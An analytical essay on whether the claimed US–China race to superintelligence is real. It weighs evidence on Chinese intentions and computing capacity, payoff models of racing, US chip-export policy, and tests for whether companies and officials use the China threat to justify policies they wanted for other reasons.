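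The payoffs in the table also depend on whose interests are counted. As Grace noted in Time, most people have little stake in whether Meta beats Microsoft, while the researchers and investors involved may care a great deal. A company can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma with its competitor even if the public, which bears the risk, is not in one.

Another factor is the share of a safe winner's gain that reaches the loser. Armstrong and colleagues treated this as part of enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on their model to study the effect of giving losers part of the winner's gain, which makes losing less frightening. Aschenbrenner's proposal to offer China a share of the benefits would also work by raising this share, if China believed the offer.

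The tables from the start of the section show how these estimates interact. Treat the prisoner's dilemma as the payoffs when nothing goes wrong. Let a disaster be worth −5 to each side, and let it happen with probability d whenever anyone goes fast. Going fast against a slow rival is then worth 5(1 − d) − 5d, or 5 − 10d. At d = 10 percent this equals the 4 from mutual restraint. At d = 20 percent it is 3, the figure in the assurance game, and the whole table becomes:

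| Disaster risk of 20% | Rival slow | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| Actor slow | 4, 4 | −1, 3 |
| Actor fast | 3, −1 | 0.6, 0.6 |

The best reply is now to go slow against a slow rival and fast against a fast one, as in an assurance game. If a safe solo win were worth 10 instead of 5, the switch to an assurance game would come at d = 40 percent, so a person who values supremacy highly can still see a prisoner's dilemma at the same level of danger.

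Going fast remains the best reply to a fast rival here as long as d is below 100 percent, because the danger is the same whether one side races or both do. Sharing the gains can change that. Suppose a safe winner gives x of its 5 to the loser. If two racers are equally likely to win, the payoff when both go fast stays at 0.6. With d at 20 percent, going slowly against a fast rival is worth 0.8x − 1, which is more than 0.6 once x is greater than 2.

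## Checking what the named rival is doing

All of these models assume the rival wants to arrive first. Whether the real rival wants that needs to be checked, because people have got it wrong before. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the work less cautious than it should have been. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes their regret and adds that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI before.

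The first two premises of a race claim are that a named rival is heading for the same goal and that it will continue whatever we do. Both depend on estimates of the rival's intentions, which are hard to make for China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that Chinese officials debate policy in private, so scholars have to infer what Beijing intends from its public messages and successive revisions of its rules.

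### What each kind of evidence can show

A piece of evidence is useful if we'd be much more likely to see it when the rival is racing to superintelligence than when it isn't. A new state fund for AI would be unsurprising either way, so it is weak evidence.

Finding no trace of a secret programme is weaker evidence against it if the programme would be easy to hide. To take invented numbers, suppose an analyst gives a 20 percent chance to a secret Chinese superintelligence programme, looks for it and finds nothing. If such a programme had a 30 percent chance of escaping notice, the analyst should now put its probability at about 7 percent (0.06 out of 0.86). If it had an 80 percent chance of escaping notice, the probability drops only to about 17 percent. People who disagree about whether hidden programmes exist often disagree about how hard they are to hide, which they could investigate.

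| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Official plans | What leaders want ministries and companies to work on | Secret aims, or aims that leaders have yet to form |
| Spending | How big an effort could be | Its goal, since factory robots and superintelligence can come out of the same budget |
| Computing capacity | Roughly how large a model the rival could train | What it would do with more |
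| Centralised resources | A push led by the state | A race that private companies run by themselves |
| Secrecy | That someone thinks the work is worth protecting | Whether the motive is military or commercial |
| Released models | The least that a developer can do | Its best unreleased work, or how much it copied |

All six bear mainly on the first premise. The best evidence on whether the rival will continue regardless of what we do is how it reacted when we changed course in the past.

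### The case that China is not racing to superintelligence

The best-known statement of this case is a book chapter, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the chapter's main claim, that the story of the United States and China racing to dominate the world "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that nobody can race alone, and that people describe AI as a race in this strong sense almost only in the West. He thinks it plausible that AI could one day give its leader a lasting advantage, but disputes that this is China's goal.

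China's official plans mostly support him. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on spreading AI across industries to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". But "explore" is a cautious verb, and the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide usefulness more than superhuman intelligence. An American who sees "AGI" in a translated Chinese plan may therefore read more into it than the planners meant.

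Ó hÉigeartaigh made a fuller argument with the independent researcher Kristy Loke in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods were promising but probably not enough to reach it. They saw no sign of a Manhattan-style project. They also point to a law of April 2025 that promised private businesses stronger protection, which a government about to take over its AI industry would have little obvious reason to pass. AI has improved enormously since they wrote in 2025, and the advisers' doubts are the part of their evidence most likely to be out of date.

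The evidence on computing is newer. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of the largest sites in China, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. The estimate compares only two sites, though, and a country can spread its chips over many. National output is a better guide, and Anthropic's estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 also puts China far behind.

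Even 4 percent could be enough for a serious project if the state gathered it in one place, because Nvidia's chips are divided among many buyers. Centralisation is therefore one of the more informative signs to look for. Transformer calls it a necessary condition for any serious state-led effort to build AGI at scale, and reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing. This is good evidence against a state-led programme but no evidence against a race among private companies, and the United States hasn't pooled its computing either.

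Spending is harder to interpret. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Transformer's figures for companies suggest the opposite. Zhipu AI, one of the best-known Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The two comparisons may well cover different things, such as government budgets in one and private investment in the other, so it helps to check what a spending figure counts when someone uses it in a race claim.

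Rendall and colleagues add that AI doesn't yet show the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese developers have published the weights (the numbers needed to run a model) of many of their best models. This openness is evidence that they aren't pursuing a decisive strategic advantage, but it's weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that is behind can win users by publishing its weights and has no lead to give away.

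The biggest weakness in this case is that much of the evidence might show only that China can't race at the moment. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' focus on other kinds of progress both to constraints on the industry and to Beijing's policy. Kwan Yee Ng of the consultancy Concordia AI told Transformer that, with fewer advanced chips and less capital, it would make no sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scaling. If the shortage of chips explains most of their behaviour, more chips would change it. One way to test this is to watch whether Chinese developers use any extra computing power to train much larger models or to serve more customers.

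### The case that it is, or soon could be

Some of China's most important companies say they are aiming for AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective, and Transformer notes that the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have stated the same goal. Chief executives do say such things to impress investors, but it would be strange to take Sam Altman at his word and dismiss the same claim from Alibaba.

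Transformer replies that Chinese scientists have varied ideas about what AGI is and how to reach it. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that real AGI must be able to act in the physical world. This is a good reason to expect Chinese research to look different from American research, but not to think the goal is different, because someone who believes the way to AGI is through robots is still trying to reach it.

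Talk of superintelligence has also become more common in China. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, cite, as evidence against their view, an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to discuss it. In January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng 2026), a conversation between Peng, one of its commentators, and the AI safety researcher Zeng Yi about why superintelligence had become a worldwide concern. They treat superintelligence as a separate subject from general AI, which Peng says people discuss with enthusiasm. Chinese readers and officials therefore know the concept, but newspaper discussion does not show that China is funding work on superintelligence.

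Chinese AI companies' recent statements about their research count more against sceptics of the race claim. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". The same post gives the impression that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they are convinced that AGI is coming but not superintelligence. If that's right, they do not share the goal that American race claims attribute to them. But recursive self-improvement is supposed to lead from AGI to superintelligence, and a company could start that process without believing superintelligence will result.

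The Chinese government is clearly interested in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that Xi Jinping, at a study session in 2018, ordered the country to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, took this as a sign that Beijing was turning AI from a technology priority into a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. Amadori and colleagues mention a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI and robotics, and a Reuters report that the authorities told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that Americans would press them for confidential information. The warning suggests that Beijing thinks its AI developers know things worth protecting, but a government could think the same about people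 who work on chip design or electric cars.

In *The Great AI Game* (2026), an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth argues that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China alone, because the best models, computing and talent will help decide which of them dominates the world. If Späth is right, China has a strong reason to race. But governments often fail to act on strong reasons, particularly when they don't yet believe in the technology, so Späth's argument about the stakes is not evidence of what China is doing.

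Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led all models with published weights on one independent index in early December 2026 (Sebastian Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). In mid-November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights. Alibaba says the model performs about as well as Anthropic's and OpenAI's models (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026). DeepSeek says Huawei's chips already handle a substantial share of the live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026).

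These releases show that a shortage of chips does not keep Chinese developers out of the competition. They are weaker evidence that those developers can advance independently of American ones. If Chinese developers owe part of their strength to copying and distilling American models, China's pace depends on America's, which undermines the premise that China will keep advancing whatever America does. Such borrowing is common in AI, according to an article on the law and security site Lawfare.

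Moonshot also removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). That fits badly with the picture of a rival that sacrifices everything to capability. But the drop was small and the model still far outscored its predecessor, so it doesn't prove much about what Moonshot would give up in a crisis.

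*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that American intelligence could look for a large secret Chinese programme by tracking the electricity that data centres draw from the grid, chip smuggling, and the most important organisations and researchers. A programme big enough to compete would probably have noticeable effects on several of these. If the state took a large share of Huawei's chips, Alibaba and DeepSeek would run short. A small team working on better algorithms would be much easier to hide, and estimates of computing capacity can't rule it out.

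A sudden change in Chinese policy is perhaps a more realistic worry than a secret project. China has the engineers, the electricity and several companies near the frontier, and its government could order those companies to pool their chips. Evidence that it hasn't done so by December 2026 doesn't rule out its doing so later. At present the first premise is well supported if the goal is strong general AI and the rivals are Chinese companies. There is little public evidence that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence, which Aschenbrenner's argument requires.

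### What Beijing has been saying lately

Chinese officials have talked about AI a great deal since September 2026, mostly about control. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes them as focused on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer. *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (The News International, 2026) reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power and the country's stability. In the same week, China rejected American talk of AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering". *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column in Singapore's The Straits Times, concludes that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart.

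A government that worries about losing power has reason to distrust any AI system it can't control, whatever the Americans do. It also has reason to want powerful AI that it can control. Chen's warning is therefore slight evidence that China won't race recklessly, but it isn't evidence that China will move slowly.

The strongest statement came in November, when *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could leave AI with goals that people never intended, and that humanity might not survive. Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk, as jacquesthibs reports. *Qiushi* is written for the Party, and what a government tells its own officials is usually better evidence than what it tells foreigners. But some readers may take the article as only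 the journal's own view, and it didn't call for slowing down. It could also unintentionally encourage racing, because an official who learns that AI might improve itself explosively could decide that China should get there first.

In September, Xi told Trump that the two countries could go on discussing AI and jointly prevent its misuse, according to the Chinese account described by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*. After the two met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but jacquesthibs found little more detail in China's own record of the meeting. Such statements are easy to make, but they are evidence against the claim that Beijing will not discuss limits. Gao Wen's rejection in December of American calls for a slowdown supports that claim. We can't infer from any of these statements how China would respond to an offer that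 included dates and inspectors.

Chinese statements that mention "superintelligence" are now harder to interpret, because a Chinese diplomat who uses the term with Americans may just be politely adopting Trump's name for AI. In September Trump began to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI", and the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "attaches importance" to the new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

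### The same evidence for American companies

Showing that the American frontier developers are racing requires much less inference. Altman has written that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, "to superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Meta has set up a laboratory to pursue superintelligence, and a start-up called Safe Superintelligence has announced that it will make nothing else. Amadori and colleagues cite all three examples. American companies are also spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, which Transformer says they are doing to create AGI, and they own sites on the scale of Colossus 2.

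An old Anthropic pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues also quote, is more revealing than most public statements. In it, Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The pitch described a race between companies in which a short lead could become permanent. This is the commercial version of the premise that winning brings a large and lasting gain, and it would give Anthropic a reason to hurry even if China had no AI industry.

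Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the race to AGI is real but that American companies are running it against each other, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification". Whatever the motive for citing China, the speaker may have named the wrong rival. A company's managers could test this by imagining that every Chinese laboratory closed tomorrow. If they would keep the same release dates because of what OpenAI or Google might do, "China will not stop" doesn't explain those dates.

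China matters to American companies, but how much depends on who pauses and for how long. If one American company stops for a month, it loses ground mainly to other American companies. If all of them stop for a year, their nearest competitors are Chinese, and Späth observes that models with published weights have consistently closed the gap with the frontier within months. So "China will not stop" is a poor objection to a rule that delays one company's release by six weeks. It is a much more serious objection to a long national moratorium, but it would still need evidence that Chinese developers could continue at the same pace with no new American models to learn from.

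### Selling chips to the rival

A government's actions also show how far it believes its own race claims. Computing power is the resource China lacks most, and the United States controls much of the supply. Yet Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200s to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently been racing.

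The sales are very hard to reconcile with a belief that the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate the world. They fit much better with the commercial idea of winning held by David Sacks, who has argued that having Chinese AI systems run on American chips is better than giving China a reason to build its own.

The chip sales have other possible explanations. Nvidia lobbied against the export controls, a president may trade chips for something else in a negotiation, and different parts of a government often want different things. So the sales don't prove that any one official is insincere, and they aren't direct evidence of China's aims. But officials who support the sales can't also cite a race to superintelligence as the reason for rejecting safety rules, unless they explain why a few months of testing would help China more than a shipment of chips, its scarcest resource.

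Sacks also assumes that China's effort to make its own chips depends on what America sells it. That is reasonable, but it contradicts the premise that China will go on whatever America does. If American decisions can change how hard China works on chips, they might also change how hard it works on AI.

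## Testing whether the claim defends a choice made for other reasons

David Sacks favours selling American chips to China. He also helped to stop a plan for testing American AI models by arguing that it could hand China the lead. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he called President Trump in May 2026, on the morning Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI. Trump postponed the order, which would have set up a voluntary system for companies to show the government their most advanced models before release.

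Sacks may have meant what he said. If winning means that the world runs on American technology, as he has put it, then selling chips abroad and releasing models quickly both help. But he may also have disliked the order for reasons that had nothing to do with China, and picked the argument most likely to move a president. Nothing we could learn about Chinese laboratories would tell us which. That takes evidence about the speaker, and four tests can supply some:

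1. **Gain.** Does the speaker benefit if the audience accepts the conclusion? If so, the speaker has a motive for making the claim, true or false.
2. **Opposite policies.** Do people with different interests draw opposite policies from the same premise? If so, the premise doesn't settle the policy, and something else must.
3. **Audience.** Does the speaker tell other people something different? If two versions contradict each other, the speaker probably doesn't believe one of them.
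4. **Vanished rival.** Would the speaker want the same thing if the rival disappeared? If so, the rival isn't needed to explain the choice.

### Who gains from the conclusion

OpenAI made one of the earliest and most direct requests on record. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch".

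Companies have since cited China in support of many other requests. Most of the examples below come from Transformer. Facebook's come from Quartz's *Zuckerberg’s talking points*, and Google's from *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri.

| Speaker | What the China argument supported | What the speaker stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2017 | Government funding for OpenAI | Billions of dollars |
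| Facebook, 2018 | Room to develop facial recognition, and no break-up of the company | New products and an intact business |
| Palantir and Scale AI, around 2020 to 2024 | A larger Pentagon budget for AI | Contracts, worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for Scale |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | Defeat of SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests of powerful models | Fewer legal duties for the AI companies it invests in |
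| OpenAI, 2025 | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright limits on training data | Computing power, a large customer and cheaper data |
| Google, 2025 | A federal law overriding state laws on frontier models | One set of rules to follow |

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, compares advertisements, industry papers and testimony to Congress with the contracts, budgets and appointments that followed. Transformer's article, which one of the four wrote, draws largely on this paper. The paper's main finding is that the technology industry used the race with China to promote a wide range of policies, including export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Under Biden, a network that included former Google chief Eric Schmidt, RAND and Anthropic cited the race to press for keeping advanced chips from China.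 Under Trump, investors and companies close to the White House have cited it to argue for exports and deregulation.

A warning followed by a contract doesn't prove that the warning was insincere, or even that it led to the contract. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. ChatGPT came out in the middle of that period, and the request would probably have grown even without warnings about China.

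A claim isn't false just because the speaker gains from it. Aircraft manufacturers profited from warnings about Germany in the 1930s, and the warnings were right. Almost everyone who argues about AI policy stands to gain something, so checking whether a speaker gains distinguishes few of them from the rest.

If every policy that a company says China makes necessary is one it already wanted, that is better evidence that the claim is a justification than the mere fact that the company would gain. A company that believed it was in a contest for national survival might also be expected to ask for something it would dislike, as OpenAI would if it asked to pool its chips with Google's. Transformer reports that OpenAI's 2025 comments on the US government's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and invoke it in every proposal. Anthropic's submission to the same consultation is more mixed.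 Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly, which could cause Anthropic trouble.

Money spent on elections shows how much a company wants a policy. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise unlimited sums to influence elections). It has raised over $100 million to back candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Those aims usually favor the same candidates, but they could conflict over a candidate who is tough on China and also wants mandatory safety tests. If the committee spent heavily against that candidate, countering China would seem to be the less important aim.

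Critics of race claims have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which once gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic and funded several of the groups behind the Biden-era controls. The article also criticises that network, which counts in its favour. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, cites a poll published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI. In that poll, 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models for safety. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI alongside two Chinese scientists, the head of the American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, said that American lawmakers were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. This was also an argument from motive,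 and it did not address whether cooperation would work.

### One premise, opposite policies

Anthropic and Nvidia both say America must win. Anthropic wants tighter controls on the chips that China can buy, because it thinks AI will soon be powerful enough to change the balance of power among nations. Nvidia calls export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology. Each company's idea of winning suits its business. Nvidia loses chip customers because of the controls, and Anthropic sells AI models in competition with Chinese developers who need those chips.

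This shows that "we must beat China" isn't enough to settle a government's chip policy. The government also needs to know how soon AGI might arrive and whether Chinese chipmakers would improve faster if America cut them off. Anthropic and Nvidia disagree about such questions, and their interests could be influencing their answers. That doesn't show that the premise they share is false. If two doctors agree that a patient has pneumonia, and each prescribes a drug made by a company that pays him, their conflicts of interest are a reason to check the evidence on the drugs.

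The match between belief and interest also has an innocent explanation, which is that the belief came first and the commercial interest followed from it. Transformer says Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because its pace of progress alarmed them. People who already thought AI could be decisive and dangerous started Anthropic, while people who see AI as a product to sell everywhere may be more comfortable at another company.

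Governments have also used the race to justify opposing policies. The Biden administration cited it as a reason to keep chips from China, and the Trump administration kept talking about a race while reversing much of the policy. Abiri quotes Senator Ted Cruz in 2025 saying that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style regulation. Two years earlier Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, launched a framework for AI legislation and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could "set the rules of the game" if America didn't.

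Companies that face the same Chinese competitors split over Trump's order. Kahn reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured voluntary vetting, while Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg called Trump as part of the last-minute push against it. So a company can worry about China and still accept government testing. Self-interest may also explain this split. Anthropic had already shown its Mythos model to the government and limited its release, because the model was unusually good at finding ways to attack computers. The order would have required little of Anthropic beyond what it was already doing.

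Sacks's two positions are consistent with a race for customers. But Kahn says Sacks also sees the United States in a potentially existential race to develop advanced AI, and that view is hard to reconcile with selling China the chips.

### What speakers tell other audiences

In April 2018 Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on 87 million Facebook users. According to the U.S. Senate's record, Senator Orrin Hatch asked which changes in the law would help and which would not. Zuckerberg proposed simpler explanations of how companies use data, and more control for users. He then accepted that facial recognition should require special consent, Quartz reports, but said that American companies still had to be able to innovate in that area, "or else we’re going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

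Mark Zuckerberg had a point about facial recognition. China had three companies devoted solely to it, each worth over a billion dollars, and the United States had none. But Quartz also notes that he had spent years courting Beijing. He had met Xi Jinping and lectured in Mandarin, and Facebook was reportedly building censorship software in the hope of entering the Chinese market.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, has since made a much more serious allegation. At a 2025 Senate hearing, Senator Chuck Grassley said she had disclosed that Facebook briefed the Chinese Communist Party and its army on AI, knowing that this would help China's AI programme (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). If that is true, Facebook was helping the rival it later warned Congress about. Meta says her book mixes old news with false accusations about its executives. She had a grievance, since the company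 fired her in 2017, but she testified under oath while facing a legal order not to promote the book.

Even the undisputed part is awkward for Zuckerberg, though it doesn't prove that he was insincere in 2018. Beijing still blocked Facebook that year, and someone who has given up on a market may sincerely come to see the companies that dominate it as a threat. To show insincerity, the audience test should compare conflicting statements made at about the same time, when the speaker had learned nothing new in between.

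Sacks comes closer to that. He attended briefings on the executive order in the week of the signing and reportedly indicated that he wouldn't oppose the voluntary testing. He then told Trump that the testing would work as a licensing system in practice and that a later administration could make it mandatory. He may have thought harder about it over a few days. But an official who heard only the briefings would not have known that he considered the order a danger to the American lead.

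Some speakers do well on this test. Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would "hand over its power" to adversaries, according to Abiri, and he has since made much the same argument in essays and interviews. Anthropic's old pitch to investors focused on a different race, in which a few companies would get too far ahead for others to catch up. The two arguments are compatible, but Congress and investors each heard the one that would interest them most.

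Biden's senior officials seem to have been more worried about China in private than in public. Axios reporters, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation they had with these officials came back to China. The officials also talked about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but they were "unusually blunt" that their moves were meant to keep China from getting there first. If officials made race claims only for show, we'd expect them to sound more worried in public than in private. But background conversations with reporters aren't completely private, and officials also use them to shape the news.

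### If the rival disappeared

A photographer captured a page of the notes Zuckerberg took to the 2018 hearing. If anyone asked about breaking up Facebook, he planned to say that American technology companies were a "key asset for America" and that a break-up "strengthens Chinese companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018). Facebook would very probably have opposed a break-up even if China had had no internet companies. Chinese competition might have been a good reason for Congress to leave Facebook whole, but it wasn't needed to explain why Facebook wanted that.

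We can't observe what developers and officials would do without competition from China, so this test relies on indirect evidence. Dates are often the best evidence, since a reason that emerges after a choice can be used to defend it without having caused it. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, the same day that DeepSeek released R1. Sacks then said that R1 showed Trump "was right to rescind the Biden EO". R1 may have shown that, but Trump did not need it to make the decision.

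The postponement of the May 2026 order provides more evidence, because people gave several explanations for it and only one depends on competition with China. Trump said that the order "gets in the way" of America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites people who said that several chief executives couldn't come to the ceremony.

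Frazier and Rozenshtein, who read a leaked draft, report that the order let companies give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release and stated that it created no mandatory licensing. It could have slowed the United States only if companies volunteered or if participation later became compulsory. Frazier and Rozenshtein support this kind of review, but they accept that losing 90 days is a real disadvantage in a fast-moving race and that a person could sincerely think the security gain too small to justify it.

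O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* that Trump signed a similar order on June 2, less than two weeks after postponing the ceremony. The new version was nearly identical but cut the review window from 90 days to 30, according to LaCasse in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*.

This makes the anonymous source's explanation look weaker than it did in May. A president who simply hated regulation could have let the order die, and the executives' absence would explain a new date but not a shorter window. A real worry about losing time to China would explain the shorter window, but a concession to companies that didn't want to wait three months to sell a product would explain it equally well. We therefore can't tell from the order's text which of these two motives was behind it.

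Kahn describes Sacks as believing that any federal regulation of AI would hurt American companies and delay the technology's benefits. Neither belief depends on China, so he would probably have opposed the order even without a Chinese rival. His fear of China could still be real. People often have two reasons for a choice, either of which would be enough, and then the vanished-rival test shows only that the reason they gave wasn't necessary. Legislators therefore shouldn't expect Sacks to drop his opposition even if they could satisfy him about China, for example with a treaty that bound both countries to the same tests.

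### Threat inflation

Political scientists studied such claims long before AI. They call it threat inflation when someone describes a danger as greater than the evidence supports, whether knowingly or not.

Jack Snyder's book *Myths of Empire* (1991) offers an explanation of why whole governments defend choices they made for other reasons. Snyder asked why great powers have so often expanded until they drove their neighbours to unite against them, and he found much of the answer in domestic politics. An aggressive policy brings large gains to a few groups and small losses to everyone else, so only those few groups organise. They are also persuasive because they often know most about the foreign danger. They then back one another's projects in return for help with their own.

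Germany before 1914 was one of Snyder's main cases. The navy and heavy industry wanted battleships, which alarmed Britain. Landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which angered Russia, and the army wanted plans for a rapid offensive. The groups formed a coalition and got their programmes, but the country ended up with more enemies than any of them had wanted. The coalition justified the result to the public with stories that hostile powers were encircling Germany. Snyder adds that leaders can come to believe such stories if they repeat them long enough.

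Much of this fits AI. The profits from fast development go to a few companies and their investors, while the public carries most of the risk of an accident. Those companies also know far more about their unreleased models than the officials who would regulate them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, finds that industry and national security groups use the race as an argument against antitrust and privacy rules, and that rapid moves toward more state support for AI have followed. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, even people with excellent reasons for a policy will mention China when they argue for it, so we can infer little about their motives from the mention.

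The bargaining part of the theory fits less well. Snyder's groups helped one another get what they wanted, but Nvidia and Anthropic, though they use the same slogan, are trying to defeat each other over chips.

Snyder's theory also can't show that a particular threat is exaggerated, because that requires a separate estimate of the threat. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This is useful evidence about who spreads the story, but the story could still be true. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, criticises American strategy while accepting that the competition and the risks are real. Saying that Chinese companies are strong competitors doesn't inflate the threat, but asserting as fact that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence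 does, whatever the speaker's motive, because there is little public evidence for it.

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries should give up safety rules to win the AI race. He accepts the goal of national security and tests whether deregulation would serve it. He rejects three assumptions behind the belief: that a lead gained through speed will last, that regulation slows innovation, and that racing without safeguards makes a country safer on balance. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months, and argues that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty. He also thinks deregulation makes propaganda, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI more likely. He concludes that the belief persists because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians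 who want simple stories.

That conclusion about motive holds only if the argument is so weak that self-interest alone could explain why people make it, and it isn't quite that weak. Someone who expects AI to start improving itself rapidly can answer that a small lead at the right moment would be enough. Much of the research on whether regulation slows innovation concerns environmental rules, as Abiri acknowledges, and its findings may not apply to AI. His case against deregulation is strong, but informed people could reject it for reasons other than self-interest.

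Abiri sees a similar pattern in China. Its 2023 rules for generative AI (systems that produce text and images) dropped a draft requirement for blanket licensing but kept strict controls on content. Scholars he cites link the lighter approach to competition with the West. The evidence for China is more circumstantial, and the audience test is especially hard to run there because outsiders seldom hear more than one version of the claim.

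### Lying, motivated belief and honest error

If a race claim is wrong, the speaker may have lied. Or they may have believed it because it was convenient, and looked less hard at the evidence against it. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and people usually can't tell when they're doing it. The speaker may also have made an honest mistake that they would have made with nothing at stake. Abiri cites work by Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon on "hawkish biases", systematic errors that push people toward competitive strategies and can affect even those with no shares in any AI company.

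Lying is the easiest of the three to establish, if the right documents exist. If an executive admitted in a memo that the rival had no such programme, then testified a week later that it did, the memo would be close to proof. Nothing in the record described here is that clear, though the 2017 pitch comes closest. The official who called it a sales pitch was describing its purpose, and Altman could have believed what he was selling. China's government published its national AI plan that year, and an ambitious listener might have exaggerated it into a Manhattan Project that didn't exist. To call the pitch a lie, we would need to know what Altman had heard about China and what he concluded from it.

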